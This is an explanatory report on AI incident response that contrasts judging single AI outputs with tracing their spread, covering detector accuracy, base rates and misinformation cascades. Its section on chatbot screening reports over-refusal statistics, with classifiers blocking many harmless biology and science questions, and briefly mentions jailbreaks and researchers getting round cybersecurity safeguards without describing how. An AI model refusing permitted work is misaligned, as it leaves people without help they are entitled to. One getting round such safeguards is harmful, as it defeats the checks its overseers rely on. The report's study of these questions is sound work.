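# Judging single AI outputs and tracing their spread: what AI incident response needs

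## What is the difference between judging an output and tracing its spread?

Monitoring AI-generated content means checking what AI systems produce, and what happens to it afterwards, to find and limit harm. It takes two forms, which people often treat as one although they rely on different evidence. In the first, a person or a program examines a single item, such as an image, a text or a piece of code, and judges whether it is harmful or whether an AI model made it. In the second, investigators work out where an item came from, where its copies went, who saw them and what other people built from them.

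An invented example can help show the difference. At eight one morning, a user asks a chatbot for a photograph of a long queue outside a high-street bank. The chatbot produces one, and the user posts it on a social network with a caption claiming the branch is running out of cash. The bank is solvent and nobody is queueing. Other users crop, screenshot and repost the picture. By noon, a news site has embedded one of the reposts in its live coverage, and some of the bank's customers have begun to move their money.

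In 2023 Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, made fake pictures of bank queues for Newsweek in roughly ten seconds. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told the magazine he doubted that such pictures would drive people to withdraw their savings. In a later British study, the group Say No to Disinfo showed AI-made samples to UK bank customers. A third of them said they were "extremely likely" to move their money and a further 27 per cent said they were "somewhat likely" to, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). Survey answers are a weak guide to what people do with their savings, so the study doesn't refute Ajder, but it makes the risk harder to dismiss.

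### Four questions about one picture

Anyone who has to deal with the bank picture will want to know four things:

1. Is it harmful or false?
2. What made it?
3. Where are its copies?
4. Who saw it, or built something on it?

An *artifact* is one item of content that a person or program can examine on its own, such as an image, a video, a text, a file or a piece of code. An *output* is an artifact that an AI model produced. The bank picture is an output. If a journalist wrote the news article around it, the article is an artifact but not an output.

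*Output classification* means judging whether a single output, such as the picture, is harmful or false, using its content and sometimes the prompt that led to it. A program can do this as soon as the chatbot makes the picture, because all the evidence is in one place. But that evidence may not be enough. A picture of a queue outside a bank is harmless in itself, and the same file could be used on the cover of a novel about the Depression. The falsehood is in the caption, which the user wrote afterwards. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications*, make the related point that when a picture comes with text, a checker has to test whether each part is authentic and also whether the picture shows the events in the caption. Classifiers make mistakes even when they have the caption.

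"AI-made" and "false" are also different labels. In October 2026, an account on X posted a picture of an elderly couple in their underwear near masked rioters in Paris, and wrote that the rioters had robbed them. For *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026), Lead Stories ran the picture through a detector for SynthID, a watermark (a hidden pattern that an AI tool places in what it generates), and found one. OpenAI's own checking tool then identified the picture as made with OpenAI's software. But Dominique Rizet, a police correspondent on French television, had reported the robbery the night before, based on a police message. Lead Stories classed the story as unconfirmed, so the fake picture may illustrate a real event.

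The OpenAI result in that case goes a little beyond classification because it identifies a maker. *Source tracing* means working backward from an artifact to the model, account or file it came from. Those can be three separate findings. For the bank picture, they would be the chatbot, the user who typed the prompt, and the original image before anyone cropped it. Watermarks and signed records attached to a file can lead to the model but seldom to the person. In the Paris case, the tools established whose software made the picture but not who used it.

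Investigators got further with a fake picture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader whom the United States took into custody in January 2026. Tal Hagin, an analyst who works from public sources, found that it appeared to come from an X user who describes himself as an AI art enthusiast and had boasted that a photo he created with AI "went viral worldwide". PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found uncropped versions of the picture and used them to detect Google's watermark.

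*Spread tracing* means working forward from an artifact to its copies, altered versions, viewers and later uses. The evidence is outside the artifact, in the logs of social networks, on other people's web pages and in private chats, and some of it is public. PolitiFact reported that one Facebook post of the Maduro picture, by the activist Benny Johnson, drew 14,000 shares. That figure covers one post on one network, so it does not give the total number of copies, and it gives even less idea of the picture's *reach*, meaning how many people saw it in any copy. Euronews (2026) recorded later uses of an AI picture that supposedly showed Maduro in the hands of American soldiers: a Polish member of the European Parliament reshared it with a jibe at Poland's prime minister, and several online outlets ran it as a real photograph.

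Where the copies are and who saw them should be traced separately, because one viewer can matter more than many others. In December 2025, Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains for safety inspections because of a fake image of a badly damaged bridge, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025). A count of views would not have predicted this, because the trains stopped when the image reached the people with the power to stop them.

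### Why one answer does not supply another

A correct label does not indicate how many people saw an output. Suppose forty people saw the bank picture before the user deleted it, or suppose the news site embedded it and half the bank's customers saw it. The file is the same in both cases, so an accurate classifier gives it the same label, but the bank's problem is trivial in the first case and serious in the second.

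Correctly labeling an image as AI-made does not stop copies from spreading. Fact-checkers exposed an AI-made image of Maduro in a solitary cell soon after it appeared in early January 2026. Annie Lab's *Taiwan media share outdated AI-generated ‘Maduro in detention’ image as real* (2026) documents that several Taiwanese news outlets, including the Liberty Times and Yahoo! News Taiwan, published it as real in March, two months after it was exposed.

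Tracing an output's spread also doesn't show whether the output is misleading. A complete map of the bank picture, with every crop, repost, viewer and embedding page, could look the same if the queue had been real, because the same people might well have reposted the photograph and the same site might have embedded it. Knowing the source doesn't settle the question either. An AI-made picture can be an honest illustration, while a genuine photograph of depositors lined up outside Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 would mislead people if someone posted it today under another bank's name.

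These questions are independent in the sense that answering one does not settle another, but they are still related. Li and colleagues describe detectors that use the way a story moves through a social network, or the credibility of those who publish it, as a clue to whether it is false, so spread can be statistical evidence about truth. Copies can also help answer questions about the source, as when an uncropped copy let PolitiFact test the Maduro picture. Someone doing one of these jobs will often need results from another and has to obtain them separately.

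No single field compares the three activities under these names, so this comparison draws on fact-checking, research on AI-generated content, food safety and computer security. Li and colleagues, for instance, cover detection in one chapter of their survey and spread in the next. The closest to a complete model comes from investigations of unsafe meat.

### Traceback and traceforward in food safety

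Officials who investigate foodborne illness separate the same jobs. *Foodborne Illness Investigations*, a staff directive from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the US agency responsible for meat, poultry and egg products, defines two kinds of tracing. *Traceback* is identifying and documenting the flow of a product back to its original source. *Traceforward* is documenting its distribution from that source to shops, warehouses, distributors and restaurants. Sampling and laboratory testing are a separate phase.

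A traceback of fruit and vegetables can reach the field where they were grown, and the US Food and Drug Administration's traceback guide has a separate section on farm investigations (FDA, 2001). The Association of Food and Drug Officials' manual for emergency teams leaves traceforward out of its traceback chapter because it is a related but different investigation (AFDO, 2025).

A label on the bank picture is much like a positive test for *Salmonella* on one packet of mince. The test shows that this packet is dangerous. Investigators still need traceback to find the plant that packed the meat, and traceforward to find the shops that still have the rest of the batch on their shelves.

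The directive allows FSIS investigators to link a product to an illness from the pattern of cases alone, so the agency can sometimes act without a positive food sample. Under the directive, the remedy depends on where the product is now. If it is still on sale, the agency can recommend a recall. If it has left the shops but people may still have it in the freezer, officials may recommend a public health alert instead. The choice is much the same for the bank picture. Copies still circulating need to be removed, and people who have already seen it need a correction.

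The comparison has limits, because meat does not copy itself and its movements can be traced through invoices and lot codes. FSIS investigators can also subpoena a firm's records. A screenshot sent to a family group chat leaves no invoice and can easily be forwarded to a thousand more. The hazard in a packet of mince also stays about the same from shop to shop if the meat is kept cold, whereas a picture can be harmless under one caption and seriously harmful under another. So a finding that the original picture is safe does not carry over to its copies in the way that a clean test on a well-kept batch of meat carries over to its packets.

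### The phases of incident response

The chatbot's maker, the social network and the bank would all have people working on the fake queue that morning. Their work is *incident response*, which means detecting, scoping, containing, repairing and learning from a harmful event. Computer security has the most developed account of it. The current US guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and replaced a guide from 2012. The old guide set out a cycle of preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review after the event. That suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team could resolve most of them in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new version therefore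 treats preparation as part of ordinary risk management, groups the response under Detect, Respond and Recover, and recommends that teams share lessons as they find them.

In plain terms, the phases of incident response are detection, scoping, containment, recovery and review. Detection means noticing that something is wrong and deciding that it counts as an incident. Scoping means estimating how far the damage extends. Nelson and colleagues describe containment as "preventing the expansion of an incident". Recovery restores normal operation, and review uses what happened to make changes for next time.

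Scoping is the hardest part of responding to the bank picture. Nelson and colleagues call estimating an incident's magnitude one of the most challenging parts of the work. They tell teams to look for signs of compromise on other potential targets as well as on the machines they know about, and warn that after a superficial search an incident can continue elsewhere unnoticed. They also advise using scope and likely impact to help set priorities, rather than handling incidents in order of arrival. The other targets are more computers when a company is hacked, but for the bank picture they are other networks, group chats and newsrooms. A team that has only labeled the picture has not yet checked any of these places.

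NIST wrote its guidance for attacks on information systems, so it fits this case imperfectly. Nobody has broken into the bank's computers, which work as they should. The legal definition that Nelson and colleagues use includes violations of acceptable use policies, so the picture could count as an incident for the chatbot's maker if its rules forbid deceptive images. It is much harder to see how the picture would count as one for the bank, which bears the loss.

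In April 2026, a post on Microsoft's security blog described how incident response changes when the system involved is an AI model. Much carries over, including clear ownership and containment before investigation. But the same prompt may give a different result tomorrow, so a team cannot confirm a repair by replaying the failure once. One gap in a safety classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees any of them. The cause may lie in a mixture of training data, user input and retrieved documents, with no single defect to find. Severity is also harder to quantify. *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, Microsoft's guidance for customers, recommends weighing the number of records involved along with the setting and who is affected, which depends partly on who saw the output.

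Microsoft also acknowledges that protecting users' privacy can make incidents harder to investigate. AI services often keep few logs, and keep them briefly, for privacy reasons, which leaves investigators with less evidence of what a user saw. A company has to settle this trade-off before an incident, because it cannot recover logs it never kept.

Microsoft makes repairs in three stages. Within the first hour, the team blocks known bad inputs, applies filters or restricts access. Over the next 24 hours, it extends those measures to related items, possibly thousands of them. Updates to classifiers and models follow when they are ready. The first-hour measures act on the AI system. In the bank case, a filter would stop the chatbot from making another such picture but would not remove the copies already posted on networks and news pages that the chatbot's maker does not run. Nelson and colleagues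 suggest authorising outside parties in advance to contain some incidents on an organisation's behalf. Their example is internet providers dealing with floods of hostile traffic. For a picture, the outside parties would be the social networks and the news site, and the chatbot's maker would first have to find out which of them held copies.

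## How reliably can a single output be judged harmful or AI-made?

Before the chatbot's maker can ask a social network to take down copies of the bank picture, someone has to find that picture among everything the chatbot produced that morning. This is done by output classification, and its reliability depends a good deal on whether the classifier has to judge that an output is harmful or that AI made it.

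Many social media platforms treat whether a post is harmful and whether it is AI-made as separate questions, though people often confuse them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the published policies of 40 popular platforms. Just over two-thirds describe how they govern AI content, most commonly by applying their existing rules on harmful content to posts made with AI and by disclosing the use of AI, usually with a label. For example, an AI picture of a sunset may need a label even though it breaks no rule on harmful content.

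Most kinds of harmful content can be made without AI. People sent threats, ran scams and posted stolen intimate photographs long before image generators existed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) confirms that criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent, but it found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. So nobody can say with much confidence what share of harmful content a perfect AI detector would find. It would also flag many harmless pictures and miss genuine photographs with false captions.

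### From a score to a decision

A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from labeled examples to score an artifact. The image detector in *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a compact example. It applies fixed filters to a picture to bring out fine texture, mismatches between neighbouring pixels and odd relations between the colours. It also measures how the picture's detail divides between broad shapes and fine grain. A small network combines these measurements into a score between 0 and 1. The program labels the picture AI-made if the score is above 0.5.

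That 0.5 is the *threshold*, and a person chose it. Lowering a threshold catches more of what the classifier is looking for and also raises more false alarms. Three numbers describe the result. For a classifier that looks for harmful outputs:

- *recall* is the share of harmful outputs that it flags;
- the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake;
- *precision* is the share of flagged outputs that really are harmful.

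For an AI detector, read "AI-made" for harmful and "genuine" for harmless.

Recall and the false-positive rate describe how the classifier treats each kind of output. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common harmful outputs are to begin with:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a chatbot produces 10 million outputs a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful outputs and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A classifier with 99 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent would catch 990 of the harmful outputs, but it would also flag 49,995 harmless ones. Its precision would be about 1.9 per cent, because only 990 of the 50,985 flagged outputs would be harmful. If human reviewers spent one minute on each flagged output, they would need about 850 hours a day.

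The classifier is not at fault here, because its precision depends on how common harmful outputs are. If 1 output in 10 were harmful, it would have a precision of almost 96 per cent. At 1 in 10,000, its false-positive rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, to roughly 0.01 per cent, before even half the outputs it flagged were harmful.

A second classifier can help because it checks only the outputs the first one flagged, where harmful outputs are much more common. If the second had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would keep about 980 harmful outputs and 250 false alarms, for a precision of around 80 per cent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since both classifiers look at the same content and may make the same mistakes.

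The first classifier missed 10 harmful outputs. Nine might stay in the chat windows where they began while a news site embeds the tenth and four million people see it, or nobody else might see any of them. Recall is 99 per cent in both cases because every miss counts equally.

### Detectors on real-world media

AI detectors have tended to do very well on their training data and much worse on what people actually share. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for deepfakes, which are realistic media generated or altered with AI. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as suspicious during 2024, many of them through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that journalists used. Seven labelers looked for each item's original source and for signs of AI, and dropped the items they could not classify.

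The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake item a higher score than a random genuine one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Compared with their results on older test sets, open-source detectors lost on average 50 per cent of their AUC on video, 48 per cent on audio and 45 per cent on images, and several ended up close to 0.5. The best commercial products did better, with accuracies of 78 per cent on video, 89 per cent on audio and 82 per cent on images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the labels depended partly on detectors' output. When labelers could not trace a clip, they called it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it.

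Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts are at least 90 per cent accurate, because their labelers disagreed on fewer than one item in ten. But agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

The best commercial image detector had a precision of 99 per cent and a recall of 71 per cent, so it missed 29 per cent of the fakes but rarely flagged a genuine image. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports 1,191 fakes and 759 genuine images in the collection. Together, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent. On a social network where only one image in a thousand is fake, the detector's precision would fall to about 7 per cent.

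Some detection failures have ordinary causes. Background music, which makers of fake audio often add, cut the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18 per cent. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 deepfake images and found that JPEG compression alone could significantly reduce performance. Social networks routinely compress uploaded images, so an image may become harder to classify as it spreads.

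Detectors also go out of date. In November 2026, Ding and colleagues tested 15 published detectors, as released, on pictures from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026. Most scored near 50 per cent, about what guessing achieves, and five passed more than 99 per cent of the fakes as genuine. After retraining on 12,660 pictures from the new collection, one of those five, AIDE, rose from 49.7 to 87.1 per cent accuracy, and Ding and colleagues' own detector reached 88.5 per cent. Retraining therefore works, at least when examples from the new generators are available. Even then, the best detector wrongly flagged about one genuine photograph in ten.

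The choice of training examples can matter more than their number. *SSAFE* (2026) reports tests of the same kind of detector trained on several image collections. The detector trained on one collection of 50,000 images caught every test picture from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 but accepted only 29.7 per cent of recent genuine photographs. Another, trained on a curated set a fifth of that size, accepted 98.3 per cent of the photographs and still caught 94.2 per cent of the GPT-Image-1 pictures, so comparing only the share of AI pictures caught would have favoured the worse detector.

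The hardest recent test, *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), uses pictures that circulated as evidence for claims about events. Yu, Zhang and colleagues followed news reports, fact-checks and social posts to collect 600 images that AI had generated or edited, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers accepted an AI image only if a disclosure, an original photograph or a published investigation showed how it was made. The team tested 24 detectors of three kinds. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of the score on AI images and the score on genuine ones, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

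| Kind of detector | Number tested | AI images caught | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that analyse only the image | 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Language models with vision, trained to spot fakes | 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General-purpose language models with vision | 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |

The best of the 24 was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model not built as a detector. It caught 60 per cent of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the photographs. The image-only program that did best on older tests averaged 95 per cent on them but scored 60.6 per cent here.

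Combining detectors helps less than one might hope, because many of them can be wrong about the same image. On 37 per cent of the AI images, at least three-quarters of the 24 detectors gave the wrong answer. Small edits were especially hard to detect. In one case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront, and the edited version served as proof that the owner had cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 detectors correctly judged both the original and the edited photograph.

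These results could overstate or understate detection accuracy. The collection holds only fakes that have already been exposed, and unnoticed ones may be harder to detect. The general-purpose models may also have been trained on some of the pictures or the fact-checks about them. On the other hand, the collection leaves out the many careless AI pictures that most detectors would catch.

A social network can judge a post's text along with its pictures. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Meta built to do this. Across Meta's platforms Facebook, Instagram and Threads, it reached a precision of 88.6 per cent and a recall of 85.3 per cent. The labels behind those figures are rough, because the team counted a post as AI-made if its text or comments mentioned AI, with phrases such as "Midjourney"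 or "AI art", or if an earlier model predicted such a keyword for it. The team then cleaned the results with human help, but posts by people who hide their use of AI could easily be mislabelled as not AI-made. The detector may therefore be better at catching posts by AI enthusiasts than posts by people trying to deceive, and the published figures don't show whether it is.

Meta ran it for six weeks on every post with more than 500 views, which came to millions of posts a day. The team then identified creators who posted AI content to excess, exempted those with high engagement, and showed the rest less often to new and occasional users. Views among occasional users rose by 0.21 per cent. This has little to do with harm, though it is a sensible way to improve a feed. Meta checked posts only after they had passed 500 views, and the exempted creators probably include some of those with the widest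 audiences.

### What it costs to screen a chatbot

Classifiers that screen a chatbot for harm work under easier conditions, because the operator sees both the prompt and the reply in the original file, before anyone has cropped or compressed it. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes programs that learn from a written set of rules about what a chatbot may discuss. They are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but raised the refusal rate for harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7 per cent.

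The second version works in two stages, like the pair of classifiers in the example above. A check that takes very little computing reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. Because the first stage only refers cases to the second, it can tolerate many false alarms. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries, and it adds about 1 per cent to computing costs. On 10 million harmless queries a day, that is 5,000 wrongful refusals instead of 38,000.

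The recall of such a system on real traffic is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many harmful conversations it missed. Anthropic relied on people who tried to break the system, and they found one high-risk weakness in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts.

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms with a more capable model, Claude Fable 5. When it released the model in June 2026, it blocked nearly all questions about biology and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the extra caution a "safety margin", meaning that the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The same post reports that after researchers at Amazon found a way round the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests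 during routine coding.

At launch, Anthropic said that under 5 per cent of sessions triggered any safeguard, but the rate varied widely by subject. A tester who publishes as seconds0 gave Fable 5 a set of 120 harmless academic questions, and 43 were blocked, mostly in biology, chemistry and medicine and none in mathematics or philosophy. The test was small and self-published, but the pattern fits what Anthropic intended. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent.

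*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that Anthropic's rewritten rules had cut biology-related diversions to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in the company's tests, though professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design was still diverted. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable. The model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

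The 0.05 per cent and 5 per cent figures measure different things, so they don't show that the safeguards became a hundred times worse. The first counts wrongful refusals per query, while the second counts sessions, which can hold many queries, and includes cases where the safeguard was right. Apart from the two outside tests, both sets of figures come from the company that runs the classifiers.

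Whether a false-positive rate is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. A user whose question goes to a slightly weaker model loses little, but an "AI-made" label on a genuine photograph of a war crime does serious harm to the photographer and the people in the picture. Anthropic argued for blocking so much biology because a single success by someone building a weapon could be catastrophic. On that assumption, annoying thousands of students is acceptable, but the same threshold would be unreasonable for a program that deletes holiday photographs.

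### Harms that the content does not show

Better classifiers would reduce all of these error rates. They would do less for outputs whose harm lies outside the file.

The false caption on the bank picture is the simplest case. The surrounding words also affect how well a classifier detects fakes. Yu and colleagues tested general-purpose models on 126 of the AI images, first with the whole post and then with the picture alone. Without the post's text and layout, the models caught on average 12.8 percentage points fewer fakes. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated two pictures of cricketers celebrating as suspect because the caption placed them together at the 2026 final. Without the caption, it classified both as real. A classifier can therefore do better when it has the context, but people who repost pictures often drop it.

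Whether satire deceives people depends on whether they recognize it as satire. In 2018 the comedian Jordan Peele voiced a fake video of Barack Obama as a public service announcement about deepfakes. A detector that flags the video as AI-made is correct, but the flag doesn't show whether the video deceives anyone. A ten-second clip from the middle may leave out any sign that it is fake.

An image alone cannot show whether the person in it consented. Two people could ask an image tool for the same nude picture of the same woman, one with her agreement and the other without, and the files could be identical. An AI label does not help, because a real photograph that a former partner posts without permission is just as much a violation. Consent was also central to the scandal over images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. A platform can avoid the question by banning all nude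 pictures, or it can ask the person shown.

Finally, an output can be one harmless-looking part of a larger plan. Anthropic found that its earlier classifiers, which judged prompts and replies separately, missed replies that looked harmless alone but were plainly dangerous when read with the prompt. Judging the two together cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. But no single exchange contains the whole plan if it is spread over several conversations, accounts or companies. In biology, even the full conversation may not reveal the purpose. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a poisoner might ask the same questions they did. For this reason, Anthropic also looks back over patterns of use, which goes beyond judging a single output. Training data raises a similar problem, since items that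 each look harmless can together pass a trait from one model to another.

### The case for checking outputs one at a time

The best argument for classification is that it can stop a harmful output before there is anything to trace. A chatbot's operator can check each reply before the user sees it, and if the check catches a harmful one, no copies exist. This matters most when one reader is enough to cause the harm. Working instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous in the hands of one capable person, and tracing their spread afterwards would only document the failure to stop them. For harms like this, how many people an output reaches hardly matters compared with the classifier's error rate.

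Screening before release would not have stopped the bank picture, because its false caption came later. Screening also works only if the operator wants it, since someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave the classifier out.

Classification also requires little information about other people. A detector needs the file and perhaps the prompt or caption, but not records of who follows whom, who opened a message or which group chat a picture reached. A newsroom can check a picture sent in by a reader without help from the network where it first appeared. Detecting a watermark, where the generator has left one, doesn't require the network's help either.

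Investigators need one copy of a picture that they know to be a problem before they can trace the others. A classifier that screens millions of outputs a day can find that copy when only a handful of people have seen it. When the classifier misses it, investigators usually learn of the picture through a complaint. For the bank picture, that would probably be a phone call from the branch manager, some hours after the first repost.

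## What does misinformation research show about spread and harm?

By the time the branch manager phones, accounts are already sharing the bank picture, and somebody has to judge how much damage it could do. Misinformation researchers have measured this kind of spread for years. People made most of the stories these researchers studied, many of them before image generators existed, but reposting works the same way whether a person or an AI made the picture.

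### The size and shape of a cascade

When one account posts something and others repost it, and still others repost from them, the accounts form a tree called a *cascade*. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, describe a cascade with four numbers:

- *size* is the number of accounts in the tree, so a post that nobody reposts has a size of one;
- *depth* is the number of reposting steps from the first post to the most distant repost;
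- *maximum breadth* is the largest number of accounts at any one step;
- *structural virality* is the average distance between all pairs of accounts in the tree, counted in links.

Structural virality separates a broadcast, in which many people repost directly from one account, from a story that passes from person to person. It is the average distance between all pairs of accounts that shared the item. Suppose one account broadcasts the bank picture and four others repost it directly, forming a star. These five accounts form ten pairs. The four pairs that include the first poster are one link apart, and the six pairs of reposters are two links apart because the path between them runs through the first poster. The structural virality is therefore (4 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 10 = 1.6.

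In a chain of five accounts, each account after the first reposts from the one before it. Four pairs of accounts are one link apart, three are two links apart, two are three links apart, and one is four links apart. The distances add up to 4 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 20 across ten pairs, so the average is 2.0.

The difference is small with five accounts and very large with a hundred:

| Tree | Depth, 5 accounts | Structural virality, 5 accounts | Structural virality, 100 accounts |
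|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 1.6 | 1.98 |
| Chain | 4 | 2.0 | 33.7 |

For a tree of *n* accounts, structural virality is 2(*n* − 1)/*n* if the tree is a star and (*n* + 1)/3 if it is a chain. The star's value approaches 2 as *n* grows, while the chain's grows without limit. Structural virality therefore depends on size as well as shape, and a value of about 2 could describe a chain of five accounts or a broadcast to a million.

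Real cascades often look more like stars, with most people sharing directly from the first poster. *How did Ebola information spread on twitter* covers 192,209 cascades about the disease, in which 91 per cent of retweets were direct.

Researchers usually have to guess part of a post's repost tree, which shows who reposted from whom. X (formerly Twitter), Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads credit every repost to the original poster, even when the reposter found the post through someone else (*Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, 2024). To rebuild the path, researchers look at whom each reposter follows and which of those accounts had already shared the post. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) uses this method, and its trees leave out reposts that users deleted before the team collected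 the data. The potential for error grows with the size of the tree, so the largest trees have the least certain shapes. A tree's size is a simple count and doesn't depend on this guesswork.

A cascade also excludes copies that people post separately. If someone posts a screenshot of the bank picture, that post starts a new cascade with no recorded link to the old one. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore treat a rumour as a collection of cascades. If ten people each tweet the same story and nobody retweets them, that makes ten cascades of size one. A bank that tracked only the first post and its retweets would miss the separate posts.

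### True and false stories on Twitter

Vosoughi and colleagues studied whether false stories spread differently from true ones. They took every story that six fact-checking organisations had investigated and searched Twitter for replies that linked to those organisations' sites. They traced each reply to the tweet it answered and collected the retweets of that tweet. This gave them about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, in which about 3 million people tweeted more than 4.5 million times.

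False stories spread more than true ones on every measure. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the largest 1 per cent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and 20 times as long to reach a chain of ten reshares. These figures understate how many people saw the stories, because the study counted only accounts that took part in a cascade.

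The accounts involved don't explain why false stories spread more than true ones. People who spread false stories had fewer followers and tweeted less than those who spread true ones. After allowing for such differences, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that falsehoods were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories equally. The team favours novelty as the explanation, but does not claim that it causes retweets. False stories differed more than true ones from what retweeters had seen in the previous 60 days, and the replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

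All of this made "farther, faster, deeper" the conventional wisdom about false news, but the differences in shape between true and false cascades come mostly from their size. Bigger cascades tend to be deeper and broader because they contain more accounts, and their structural virality tends to rise too, as the five-account and hundred-account trees show. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) drew samples from the Twitter data in which the true and false cascades had the same sizes, and the differences in shape almost vanished. Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* explains that false stories are more likely than true ones to reach 100 people, but the cascades of a false story and a true story that have each reached 100 people look much alike.

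When Juul and Ugander also matched cascades of videos, images, news stories and petitions by size, the differences in shape between those kinds of content persisted. Matching on size therefore doesn't erase every difference, which makes the lack of one between true and false news more convincing.

In *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, a set of slides, Juul explains the result with two standard models of how a disease spreads. Each model has one setting, infectiousness, and raising it makes large outbreaks more likely. Suppose an outbreak stops at exactly four people, after three infections. Whether its tree is a star or a chain depends on who happened to infect whom. Infectiousness affects whether the third infection happens, but not who infects whom. If true and false news spread by the same mechanism, and false news is simply more infectious, then cascades of equal size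 should have the same range of shapes, as the Twitter data suggest.

*Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) qualifies this by looking at individual retweets instead of whole cascades. Some differences remain when cascade size is held fixed. Retweets of false rumours led to more retweets of their own, and that number fell less steeply with distance from the first post. These are small average differences across a very large number of retweets, so they are little help in judging a single cascade.

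The shape of a cascade cannot replace a judgement of its content, and size is at best a weak hint of whether the content is true. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false rumours were over-represented among rumours with up to 1,000 separate cascades, while true rumours were over-represented among those with more. A real event such as an earthquake can start many cascades because many people tweet about it independently.

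False news doesn't favour long chains of sharing, so Ugander argues that if a network warned users about stories that had passed through many people, it would slow true stories just as much as false ones. Ugander prefers measures that make people less likely to pass on falsehoods in particular, such as asking them to think about accuracy before they share.

### Persuasion multiplied by views

A tree of reposts also doesn't show how a post affected the people who saw it. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, tried to measure this effect for COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. For each of 13,206 links about vaccines, they estimated how much seeing the link changed a person's intention to get vaccinated and how many times Facebook users saw it, then multiplied the two to get the link's impact.

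The persuasion estimates began with experiments on 18,725 people. Allen and colleagues used ratings from paid volunteers and machine learning to extend the results to links they had not tested directly. The best predictor of a link's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines were dangerous to health, according to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a false story lowers vaccination intentions by 2 percentage points in each of the 10,000 people who see it, while a misleading but accurate story lowers them by 0.2 points in each of 5 million people. Multiplying effect by audience gives a total impact of 20,000 person-points for the false story and 1 million for the accurate one. The accurate story is therefore 50 times as damaging, even though its effect on each viewer is a tenth as large.

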